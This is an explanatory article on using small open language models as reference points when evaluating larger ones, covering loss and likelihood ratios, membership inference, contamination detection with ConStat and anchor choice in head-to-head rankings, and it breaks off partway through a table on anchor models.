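# Small open models as reference points for judging larger ones

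## What is a reference model, and why use a small open one?

In AI evaluation, a reference model is a model with known or inspectable behaviour that evaluators use as a comparison when judging another model, called the target model. The target is usually larger or more capable, and is often a commercial product that outsiders can reach only through a company's servers. The reference model is often small enough to run on a single graphics card, and anyone can download it.

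Evaluators compare a language model with a reference model because most measurements of a language model are hard to interpret on their own. A score of 80% on a test doesn't show whether the test was hard. If a model predicts a passage well, the passage may have been in its training data, or it may be full of stock phrases. Running a second model through the same procedure gives evaluators a baseline, provided that certain assumptions about the second model hold.

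### Tokens, weights and loss

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. At each point in a text, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training adjusts the weights to give higher probabilities to the tokens that came next in the training text. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has about seven billion.

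The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token in turn. Researchers take the logarithm of that product and call it the log-likelihood. Reversing its sign and dividing by the number of tokens, *n*, gives the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. The whole text has a probability of 0.0625, a log-likelihood of about −2.77 (in natural logarithms) and a loss of about 0.92. A model that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

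### Open and closed models

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and see its full probability distribution. A closed model, in the paper's terms, takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and outputs text. Besides a language model, that procedure may involve hidden instructions, content filters, web search and other tools added by the provider, and outsiders cannot tell which part produced a given answer.

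Open models can be large. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, tested open models with 8 billion to 675 billion parameters, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, major open-weight releases since January 2025 have narrowed the distance to the leading closed models. "Small" is also relative. A reference may have 100 million parameters, or it may be a very large open model that is weaker than the target. The comparison depends on the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the target is than the reference on the task.

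"Reference model" has a different meaning in preference training, where developers tune a model on people's choices between answers. There, it means a frozen copy of the model that keeps the tuned version from drifting too far.

### Six jobs for a reference model

| Job | What the evaluator does | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability | Compares the target's log-likelihood for a text with the reference's | The reference did not train on the text, and otherwise finds it about as predictable as the target would |
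| Fixed opponent, or anchor | Sets every target against the same model and counts wins | Doing well against this opponent goes with doing well against others |
| Difficulty scale | Estimates how hard each question is from small models' right and wrong answers | Questions that are harder for small models are also harder for large ones |
| Grader, or judge | Has the reference score or compare the target's answers | The reference can recognise a good answer, including one it could not have written |
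| Trial run, or proxy model | Trains or tests the small model first and predicts the large one's result | The effect keeps its direction as models grow |
| Risk baseline | Measures what people can already do with available models and counts only what the target adds | The reference is available to the people in question, and the existing level of risk is tolerable |

These assumptions are less likely to hold when the capability gap is wide. If a target beats the fixed opponent in nearly every match, evaluators learn little from another win. They also can't use small models to rank the difficulty of questions that every small model fails. A grader may be unable to follow an answer that is beyond its ability. For a risk baseline, however, the gap is what evaluators want to measure.

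The risk baseline depends on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already available models make possible. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied this idea to the question of how far releasing an open model would raise or lower a given risk, relative to existing alternatives such as closed models or other technologies. When an open model serves as the baseline, it becomes the existing alternative, and the evaluator asks what risk the new system adds.

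### Why evaluators choose small open models

The plainest reason to use a small open model is that it is cheap to run. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, ran fifteen open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single NVIDIA L4, a data-centre graphics card with about 24 GB of memory. The low cost allowed them to test their five main models on five test sets, with five prompt formats and 500 questions per combination, which comes to 62,500 scored answers before any follow-up questions. Smaller models need even less memory. Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, list 0.89 GB of graphics memory for a model of 0.13 billion parameters and 9.88 GB for one of 1.7 billion. But running a model oneself takes some expertise, and Michaelov and colleagues concede that this keeps some researchers on commercial products.

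Visible token probabilities matter most for the baseline-probability job, because the evaluator needs the probability of a text she chose, not one the model wrote. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model that has provided probabilities for user-selected tokens, or the full distribution, since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, two early commercial models. In one of their examples, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something, and the evaluator wants to know whether the model gives more probability to "leaves", which is unlikely but would work, than to "water", which would not. The model's most likely completion doesn't show this, and a model asked to state its probabilities in words may not give the real ones.

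Whether a closed model returns token probabilities depends on the vendor and version. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude models never returned them, that Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro but stopped at 3.1 Pro, and that OpenAI's flagships up to GPT-5.4 still do. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) instead reports that many closed models "like GPT" return none. The two papers may describe different settings. A thread on OpenAI's user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that says token probabilities aren't available for "reasoning models". That would explain the disagreement, though a forum post is weak evidence.

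Even a service that returns probabilities may not return the ones needed for this purpose. *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) notes that OpenAI provides probabilities for only the few most likely tokens at each step. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes closed services that give probabilities for tokens the model generates but not for text the user supplies. It therefore tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by asking a yes-or-no question and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the first word of the answer. This is a weaker test than the one it ran on open models.

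Open models have less of an advantage as graders than they used to. Hsiao found that when recent flagship GPT models judge qualities that are a matter of taste, confidence stated in words, under a suitable prompt, is more reliable than confidence computed from token probabilities. A grader may therefore work well enough without visible token probabilities, but computing a baseline probability still requires them.

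Vendors also retire models. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, counted 8,931 mentions of specific models in 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of those mentions, the vendor had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. The median time from publication to retirement was 538 days. The 42% is probably too low now, because the study treated GPT-4o as having no retirement date. GPT-4o was the second most used model in the data, with about 1,300 papers, and OpenAI now lists two versions of it for shutdown on 14 January 2027. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but may give as little as two weeks for preview models.

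A commercial model can also change while its name stays the same. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of whether a number is prime, on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. An evaluator who used either model as a reference that spring would have been comparing against a different model by the summer.

Downloaded weights do not change, but a model rented from a host can disappear. Sarkar measured open models through one commercial host, mostly in early June 2026. When he queried the host again on 17 August, ten of the fifteen models named in his study were gone. Renting an open model therefore brings back much of the retirement problem, and the host may also alter the weights without notice. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to record where and when they downloaded a model and, where the licence allows, to store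 a copy they can share.

Fixed weights also let other people repeat the result, if they know enough about the rest of the procedure. Nezhurina and colleagues say that the makers of a reference baseline should document its training data, tokenizer, architecture, training schedule, computing budget and evaluation protocol. For their own models, they publish the intermediate versions and training logs along with the final weights. Most evaluators accept less, and the most serious omission is the training data. If nobody knows whether that data included the test questions (contamination), a result may still be misleading even though others can repeat it. Michaelov and colleagues list Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM as model families whose developers also publish the training data.

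### Two senses of calibration

To calibrate a measuring instrument is to adjust it against a known standard. A shopkeeper, for example, puts a certified one-kilogram weight on the scales and corrects the reading. Evaluators calibrate in this sense when they use models of known strength to determine the difficulty of test questions, or when they correct a grader's marks against a sample that people have marked.

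Calibration has another meaning in machine learning, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Researchers usually summarize this with the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. Say a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 45 right (75%), then gives 40 with 60% confidence and gets 24 right (60%). The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.09.

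Calibration error also depends on how confidence is calculated. Karmakar and Chatterjee used the raw probability of the chosen answer letter in one version, and divided it by the total probability of all valid letters in another. The calibration error differed by 0.149 on average between the two.

A model can be good in one sense and useless in the other. A model that guesses on every four-option question and assigns 25% confidence to each answer is perfectly calibrated about its own answers but useless as a grader. On MMLU-Pro, a hard ten-option test, the five main models in Karmakar and Chatterjee's study had stated confidences 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. Those confidences are too unreliable to use, but any of the five could still serve as a fixed opponent, because an opponent's confidence doesn't affect the result.

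### A worked example: what does 80% mean?

Take a test of 500 multiple-choice questions with four options each, on which a target scores 80%, or 400 right answers.

Suppose the target model scores 80% on a 500-question test and a small open model scores 78%, or 390 correct answers. That makes the target's score look much less impressive. The test may be easy, or both models may have trained on the questions. A fifth of the answer key may be wrong, in which case a model that answers correctly can't score far above 80%, and both models are already near that limit. Or the small model may be unusually strong in this subject, in which case the target's 80% is a real achievement.

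The target may not be better than the small model, and the total scores alone can't settle the question. Suppose the target got everything right that the small model did, plus ten more questions. If the models were equally good, a split that one-sided would happen by chance only about once in 500 tries. Now suppose the target got 60 questions right that the small model missed, and the small model got 50 right that the target missed. Chance would produce a lead at least that large, in either direction, more than a third of the time. The two models would then be good at different things, which their similar totals would hide.

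Now suppose the small model scores 20%, 60 points below the larger one. Random guessing would score about 25%, and would be unlikely to score as low as 20% on 500 questions. Something other than ignorance is probably lowering the small model's score, so the gap may not be due to ability alone.

Karmakar and Chatterjee produced this pattern on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Their five main models averaged 79.6% under ordinary prompts. When they prompted the models to reason before answering, the average fell to 14.2%, because the scoring program still read only the first character of each output, and the outputs now began with words like "Let" and "The". When they searched the same outputs for the stated answer, the average rose to 75.5%. On such a test, a target whose answers happened to fit the scoring program's format could lead a small model by 60 points with no difference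 in knowledge.

If the evaluator repairs the scoring and the small model still does no better than guessing, she has learned that the test is not trivial for every language model. She cannot learn from the small model's score how the target passed. The target may have trained on the questions while the small model did not, or the commercial system around the target may have looked up the answers. She needs questions written after the target's training ended to rule out the first possibility, and she has to run the target without search to rule out the second.

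## Can a small model show what a larger one saw in training?

A small model can provide evidence about a larger model's training data, but the evidence is seldom strong enough to establish whether a single text was included. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given text was in its training data. Researchers call texts in the data members and all others non-members. Evaluators use membership inference to find out whether a target trained on a test's questions, and privacy researchers use it to measure what a model reveals about the people in its data. Membership inference works far better on a small set of texts added late in training than on the huge web collections that language models are first trained on. Another method for detecting inflated test scores compares scores instead of probabilities.

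### Why a low loss is not enough

An unusually low loss on a text can mean that the text was in the training data, because training lowers a model's loss on the texts it is trained on. It can also mean that the text is easy for any model. For example, a list of the numbers from 1 to 100 has a low loss whether or not that list was in the training data.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, ran into this problem with GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with about 1.6 billion parameters. They generated 200,000 passages with the model and sorted them by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. Some of the passages with the lowest perplexity were memorised, such as the full text of a common software licence that occurs thousands of times in the training data. Many others repeated a phrase like "I love you". For two of their three ways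 of generating passages, only 9% and 3% of the passages they inspected after sorting by perplexity alone were memorised.

"Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" used smaller models to help identify passages that GPT-2 XL had memorized. If a second model also gives a passage a high probability, the passage is probably easy to predict or very common, so the paper looked for passages to which GPT-2 XL gave an unexpectedly high probability compared with the second model. It used two smaller versions of GPT-2 as references, with 117 million and 345 million parameters. It also tried a reference that isn't a language model, the file-compression program zlib, because repetitive text compresses well.

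Carlini and colleagues selected 1,800 candidate passages across all their methods. They identified 604 of these as memorised, using web searches and a check by OpenAI against the training data. With their best combination of generating and sorting methods, 67% of the candidates were memorised.

### The likelihood ratio

The usual way to compare the two models is to subtract one log-likelihood from the other:

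$$\log p_{\text{target}}(x) - \log p_{\text{reference}}(x)$$

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and a test that uses it is a likelihood-ratio test. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea but divided one log-perplexity by the other.

Suppose the target has a loss of 1.2 per token on each of two 50-token texts. Both texts then have a log-likelihood of −60, so the target alone can't separate them. If the reference has a loss of 1.3 per token on the first text and 2.9 on the second, its log-likelihoods are −65 and −145, which are 5 and 85 lower than the target's.

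The first text is probably just easy to predict. The second is worth checking, because the target gives its tokens a typical probability of about 30% and the reference gives them less than 6%. The target may have memorised the text, or it may be better at predicting that kind of text.

A large difference can arise even if the target did not train on the text. A stronger model may have an advantage of 0.1 per token on most texts, and the total grows with the length of the text. Over 50 tokens, it reaches 5, which means that the target makes the text about 150 times as probable as the reference does. Evaluators therefore run both models on many texts that they believe the target did not train on, and set a threshold that few of those texts exceed. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a likelihood-ratio test with a threshold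 set for a false positive rate of about 10%. Such a threshold would flag about 50 of 500 test questions even if the target had trained on none of them.

Researchers report two measures of success. The first, AUC, is the chance that the score ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The second is the share of members that the method finds when its threshold wrongly flags only a small share of non-members, often 1%. A method can have a high AUC and still find few members at a strict threshold. The second measure matters more to anyone who wants to accuse a developer of training on a test, because a false accusation is harmful.

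### From one reference model to hundreds

A single reference model gives the evaluator one loss for each text but doesn't show how much that loss would vary among models never trained on that text. The evaluator therefore can't tell an unusual result from ordinary variation. Stronger methods train many reference models to measure this variation. Researchers call all these methods attacks because the field grew out of work on privacy.

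The best known is the Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, which Carlini and other colleagues published in 2022. The researcher trains many models of the target's design on random samples of similar data, so that any given text is in the training data of about half of them. For each text, this produces one set of losses from models that trained on it and another from models that did not. The researcher fits a bell curve to each set and calculates how likely the target's own loss is under each curve:

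$$\Lambda(x) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(\text{target's loss on } x)}{p_{\text{out}}(\text{target's loss on } x)}$$

Suppose the models that trained on a text have an average loss of 2.8 on it and the others average 3.0, with losses in both groups normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the target model's loss is 2.8, the likelihood ratio is about 7.4 in favour of it having trained on the text. If its loss is 2.9, the ratio is 1, which favours neither possibility. For a very easy text, the two distributions are almost the same, so even a very low loss is little evidence that the target trained on it.

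LiRA needs tens or hundreds of reference models. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduces RMIA, which can work with one or two and makes up for the missing models by comparing the text in question with ordinary texts. The researcher divides the target's probability for the text by the average probability from the references, then does the same for a large sample of other texts. The score is the share of those texts whose ratios are lower than that of the text in question by a margin she chooses. In the example above, if 9,900 out of 10,000 ordinary texts of the same length had ratios that much lower than the text with a difference of 85, that text would score 0.99. This also partly corrects for a stronger target, since the target's general advantage raises the ratios for the ordinary texts too.

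Zarifzadeh and colleagues tested RMIA on models that classify images and shopping records, not on language models. With a single reference model, its AUC on one image dataset was at least 25% higher than LiRA's.

### A large test on language models

Membership inference had often done little better than guessing on large language models, and nobody knew whether the low-compute methods were the cause. To find out, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran LiRA at a scale no one had tried in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. The paper was later retitled *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*.

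The researchers trained more than 4,000 models of the GPT-2 design, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on text from C4, a public collection of web pages. In each experiment, they trained every model on a random half of a fixed pool of texts, so the texts a model was trained on (members) differed from the rest (non-members) only by chance. The largest pool held 100 million texts, while earlier studies had used fewer than 100,000. Most experiments used 128 reference models per attack.

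The attack beat guessing, but not by much. When Hayes and colleagues trained the models in the usual way, with about 20 tokens of text per parameter and one pass through the data, the AUC never reached 0.7:

| Parameters of the target | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

More reference models would hardly have helped, since going from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%. The choice of method made some difference with few references. RMIA did better than LiRA with four reference models (0.643 against 0.594), but LiRA did better with 64 (0.678 against 0.658).

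Repetition made members easier to find. One model of 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after a single pass through its data. When Hayes and colleagues trained the same design for two passes on half the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC rose to 0.744. In another model, it rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. This matters for contamination because popular test questions are likely to appear on many web pages, so a model may train on them many times.

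Of the 1,000 texts scored most likely to be in one model's training data, 713 were in it and 287 were not. For many texts, the classification could change if the researchers retrained the models with the data in a different order. Correctly identifying a training text also didn't mean that the model could recite it. For the training text that was easiest to extract among those 1,000, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

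An evaluator with one downloaded model has much less to work with than Hayes and colleagues, who built their reference models to match the target and knew what each had trained on. What their results imply for much larger targets is less clear. When they made the model larger without adding data, members of the training set became easier to find, but there was no steady trend when the data grew along with the model, as it does in the table.

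### The base model as its own reference

The results are much better for fine-tuning, a later and shorter round of training on a narrower set of texts. The evaluator often has an ideal reference in the base model from before the fine-tuning. It has the same design and tokenizer as the target and has learned the same things from the earlier data, so the differences between the two come from the fine-tuning. This reference is an open model, but it is as large as the target.

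*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) uses this pair in a method called EZ-MIA. The method uses only the places in a text where the fine-tuned model's top guess for the next token is wrong. At each one, it subtracts the base model's log-probability for the correct token from the fine-tuned model's. The score is the total of the rises divided by the total size of the falls. Say a text has four wrong guesses, with changes of +0.8, +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2. The rises come to 1.6 and the falls to 0.2, so the score is 8.

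The method ignores the model's correct guesses, which carry little information because the correct token already has a high probability and more training barely changes it. Where the model guesses wrong, training on that same text raises the correct token's probability, often without making it the top guess.

Ilić and colleagues fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on news articles. They tested the method on 10,000 texts from the fine-tuning data and 10,000 others from the same source. It had an AUC of 0.993 and found 82.6% of the fine-tuning texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. The plain likelihood ratio, with the same two models, had an AUC of 0.961 but found only 14.7% of the fine-tuning texts at the same false-positive rate.

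The results depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. LoRA, a technique that uses less compute, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. With LoRA, the share of members found fell from 82.6% to 1.5% for GPT-2, and from 99.0% to 17.6% for Llama-2, a model with 7 billion parameters.

A gain over the base model doesn't prove that a text was in the training data, because fine-tuning also teaches a model about the subject in general. In an experiment with encyclopedia text, fine-tuning raised the correct token's rank at 69% of the wrong guesses in texts from the training data (members), but also at 52% of those in other texts (non-members). The non-members mistaken for members tended to be short texts that the base model happened to predict badly. In one test they averaged 94 tokens, compared with 363 for all non-members.

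Ilić and colleagues did not test the method on pretraining data, where they expect the signal to be far weaker. The method can therefore help an evaluator who suspects that a developer fine-tuned on a test and who can run both versions of the model, but it has not been shown to help with test questions that entered the training data through a web crawl.

### Where the comparison goes wrong

The reference may have trained on the same text as the target. Both models then have a low loss on that text, the difference between their losses is close to zero, and the evaluator misses that the target has memorised it. This is a serious risk for test questions, which spread across the web and into many training sets. Wu and Cao note that the reference's data should barely overlap with the target's, and that this is hard to arrange in practice.

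The smaller GPT-2 models that Carlini and colleagues used had trained on the same data as their target, so the method relied on small models having less room to memorise rare strings. That may work for a phone number that occurs a few times, but it is less likely to work for a famous test question that occurs on thousands of pages. Pythia or OLMo would be a safer choice, because the evaluator can search their published training data for the question.

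Overlap can also spoil the comparison with a base model. In the main experiments of *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Lu, Chi and colleagues (2025) assume that the base model was not trained on the fine-tuning texts. This is reasonable for a hospital's private records but not for a public test. If the base model has already memorised the test questions, fine-tuning on them may change it very little.

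A difference between the two models' training data can produce the opposite error. Suppose the reference's data ends in 2023 and the text is a news report from 2025. The reference's loss will be high because the report contains names and events that are new to it. A target with newer data may predict the report well because it trained on other reports of the same events. The likelihood ratio will then be large even if the target never trained on this one. The same happens with legal contracts, code or a minority language if the reference has trained on little text of that kind. A wide capability gap has a similar effect, since a much stronger target may predict the next step of a difficult proof by inferring it from the earlier steps.

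One proposed solution is to make the reference resemble the target. The SPV-MIA method does this by training the reference on text that the target generates. Wu and Cao point out that this text may carry over too much of the original training data, in which case the reference is no longer independent.

The most damaging problem concerns the evidence that these methods work at all. To test one, researchers need some texts that were in the target's training data and some that were not. When a developer keeps the data secret, they usually have to guess, and often they take old texts as members and new texts as non-members. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, examined eight such datasets. They tried to tell members from non-members without running the target at all, mostly by looking for dates and telltale words. On all eight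 datasets, they beat the best published result. Four of them show how:

| Dataset | Members | Non-members | Measure | Best published attack | No model at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages on events before 2017 | Pages on events after the start of 2023 | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Books that GPT-3 had memorised | Books first published in 2023 or later | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
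| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before February 2019 | Old books added later | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| Research preprints | Papers from February 2023 | Papers from March 2023 | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The Gutenberg researchers had tried to prevent this by choosing both groups of books from the same period, 1850 to 1910. But the site had changed the header it adds to each book, so a link ending in ".htm" now ended in ".html". Even a gap of one month left traces. Papers from March 2023 were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a file template for a conference with a March deadline.

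The published attacks may still detect training data, but success on such datasets is no evidence that they do, because an attack could get the same score by responding to the age of a text. Das and colleagues recommend testing on models whose developers split the data at random before training, such as those trained on the Pile, a public text collection with an official test set.

Evaluators can make the same mistake when they set a threshold. Texts written after the target's training ended can't have been in its training data, but they also differ from older texts in names, topics and phrasing. A threshold based on them may be wrong for a test that came out years earlier. Better controls would be questions that the test's writers wrote at the same time but never published.

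### Methods that need no reference

Since a good reference is hard to find, several groups have tried to do without one. Min-K% takes the tokens in a text to which the target gives the lowest probabilities and averages their log-probabilities. The reasoning is that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few tokens that are very unlikely under the model, and a memorised text contains fewer. A later version, Min-K%++, also adjusts for how the model spreads its probability over all tokens at each point.

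Zare Zade, Qiang and colleagues (2025) use the target model as its own reference in *Automatic Calibration for Membership Inference Attack on Large Language Models*. They divide all its log-probabilities by a number called the temperature, then rescale the results so that the probabilities add up to one. A temperature above one evens out the probabilities, which they treat as imitating a less thoroughly trained version of the same model. In the simplest form of the method, the score is the difference between the original log-probabilities and the evened-out ones.

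Because this reference is the target model itself, it can't differ from the target in style or date coverage, but it also can't show how hard the text is for a model that never trained on it. Zare Zade and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three datasets, but one of them is WikiMIA, where a simple word-based classifier finds 94.7% of members. Their results on MIMIR are better evidence because its members and non-members are much more alike.

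To test whether a fine-tuned model was trained on a text, Lu and colleagues put related text before it and measure how much the model's log-likelihood for the original text rises. The related text adds little if the model has already trained on the original, so a small rise suggests that it has. The related text can come from public sources or, if none are available, from altered copies of the original. On a healthcare dataset, their method had an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.837 for Min-K%.

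When a good reference model exists, detection is worse without it. Ilić and colleagues compared several methods on nine combinations of fine-tuned model and dataset. The plain likelihood ratio with the base model had a higher AUC than Min-K%++, which uses no reference, on all nine, with an average of 0.78 against 0.62. The case for methods without a reference is stronger for pretraining, where no such base model exists.

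All the methods described so far need the target's probabilities for a text the evaluator supplies. With a closed model, she usually has only its answers.

### Inflated test scores

Answers are enough if the evaluator changes the question. Instead of asking whether the target trained on the test, she can ask whether its score is higher than its ability would predict. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination in this way. By their definition, a model is contaminated if it does better on a test than on comparable questions, relative to other models. Their method has five steps:

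1. The evaluator finds or makes a second test that is comparable to the original.
2. She runs a set of reference models on both tests.
3. She sorts the reference models' scores on each test from lowest to highest and pairs them by rank, so that the fifth-lowest score on the second test goes with the fifth-lowest on the original. A smooth curve through these pairs converts a score on one test into a score on the other.
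4. She runs the target on the second test and uses the curve to read off its expected score on the original.
5. She subtracts the expected score from the target's actual score on the original. To see how much of the gap could be due to chance, she repeats the calculation many times with randomly redrawn sets of questions and reference models.

If $s$ is the target's score on the second test, the expected score on the original is

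$$F_{\text{original}}^{-1}\big(F_{\text{second}}(s)\big)$$

where $F$ is the share of reference models that score at or below a given level. A target that would rank in the middle of the reference models on the second test should also rank in the middle on the original.

In the paper's illustration, a target model scores 60% on the second test and 72% on the original. Comparing the two scores directly would suggest that the original score is inflated by 12 points, but this ignores the difference in difficulty. The original test is harder, and reference models at the same rank score only 37% on it, so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

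What the result means depends on the second test. If it rewords the same questions, a gap suggests that the target memorised the exact wording. If it contains new questions of the same kind, a gap suggests that the target learned the particular questions but not the skill. If it is a different test of the same subject, a gap is much harder to interpret.

To check the method, Dekoninck and colleagues contaminated models on purpose. They fine-tuned two small models on questions from four well-known tests, or on reworded versions of them, and kept 61 of the resulting models. With new questions as the second test, the method detected 98.4% of these models. The best rival method detected 70.5%, even though it had help that a real evaluator wouldn't have. The method's estimates of how much the scores were inflated were also close to the true figures, which the researchers could measure by training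 on only half of each test and comparing the two halves.

They then applied the method to public models, using 20 models from Meta, Microsoft, Google and others as references. Mistral-7B, an open model from a French company, scored 39% on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, about 8 points more than expected. Llama-3-70B scored about 7 points more than expected on ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions. No reference model did significantly worse when the questions were only reworded.

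A positive verdict shows that a model's score carries over to comparable questions less well than other models' scores do, but not that the developer trained on the test. Dekoninck and colleagues found inflated scores in the top three 7-billion-parameter models on a public leaderboard, and suggested that selection might be the cause. Thousands of models compete there, and some developers choose settings by their effect on the score. The top models can then have inflated scores even if none of them trained on any of the test questions.

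The two tests may also measure different things. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 36 points above expectation on GSM8K when the second test was MathQA, another set of mathematics questions. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires an immediate choice between options. The paper suggests that Phi-2's training may have made it unusually good at written reasoning, and doesn't treat the gap as cheating. An evaluator who used only MathQA as the second test could easily have wrongly accused Microsoft of cheating.

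A negative result also has limits, because the method measures inflation relative to the reference models. If they all trained on the test to the same degree as the target, the method finds nothing. Dekoninck and colleagues reduce this risk by testing each reference model against the others, which led them to remove Mistral-7B from the set. They kept two other suspicious models, which makes the method less likely to flag an uncontaminated target but more likely to miss a contaminated one.

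The method also has problems when the target is much more capable than the reference models. Dekoninck and colleagues say the reference models don't have to match the target in ability, but if the target beats all of them on the second test, the curve has no data at that level and the expected score is an extrapolation. If the target scores close to 100% on both tests, there is almost no room for a gap. To check a leading model this way, evaluators need a harder pair of tests and some reference models nearly as strong as the target.

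## Which model should the others be compared with in a head-to-head ranking?

A mid-ranked model is usually the best one to compare the others with, because about as many of them beat it as lose to it. Benchmarks have more often used one of the strongest models available at the time.

Head-to-head rankings are for requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a cover letter. A judge, which may be a person or another model, sees two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, though judges make mistakes. The most thorough method is to compare every model with every other, but doubling the number of models roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. With 22 models there are 231 pairs, so a test of 750 prompts takes 173,250 comparisons. Using one of the models as an anchor and comparing the other 21 only with it takes 15,750 comparisons, and each new model adds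 750.

AlpacaEval, with 805 prompts, and Arena-Hard, with 750 (originally 500), both work this way. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the paper behind Arena-Hard, puts the cost of an evaluation at $20. Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) list the anchors in *JudgeArena*. AlpacaEval uses a November 2023 version of GPT-4. Arena-Hard began with the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and now uses OpenAI's o3-mini for most prompts and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing. The list includes one small open model, Aya Expanse 8B, which is the anchor for the first version of m-Arena-Hard, a translation of Arena-Hard into 23 languages.

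### Win rates and the Bradley-Terry model

A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer to the anchor's, with a tie counting as half a win. Evaluators can rank models by win rate alone, or they can use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength $s_i$ and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Suppose model A beats the anchor on 75% of prompts and model B beats it on 60%. A's odds against the anchor are 3 to 1 and B's are 1.5 to 1. Under the formula, dividing 3 by 1.5 gives A odds of 2 to 1 against B, so A should beat B about 67% of the time. Because A and B were never compared directly, the accuracy of this estimate depends on the assumption behind the formula. Public leaderboards often convert the strengths to Elo ratings,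 the scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1.

With a single anchor, it hardly matters whether the evaluator ranks models by win rate or by Bradley-Terry, because each model has only one opponent and its estimated strength rises with its win rate. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried both methods in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, with the March 2023 GPT-4 as anchor. When the judge gave plain win-or-lose verdicts, the two rankings' correlations with human preferences differed by about 0.01 at most. Bradley-Terry becomes useful when models have faced different opponents, since it gives more credit for beating a strong one.

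### A test of 22 anchors

For years, few researchers checked whether the choice of anchor changed the ranking. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tested this in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026). They had five open models judge every pair of answers from 22 models to each of the 750 prompts in the current Arena-Hard, for a total of 866,250 comparisons. They could then treat any one of the 22 as the anchor, rank the models using only its matches, and see how close the result came to the ranking from all pairs.

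Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, which scored 0.957, meaning 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, which scored 0.818, with 21 pairs in the wrong order.

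o3 was also the strongest model in the group, and it was the worst anchor with all five judges:

| Judge | Best anchor | Agreement with all pairs | Agreement with o3 as anchor |
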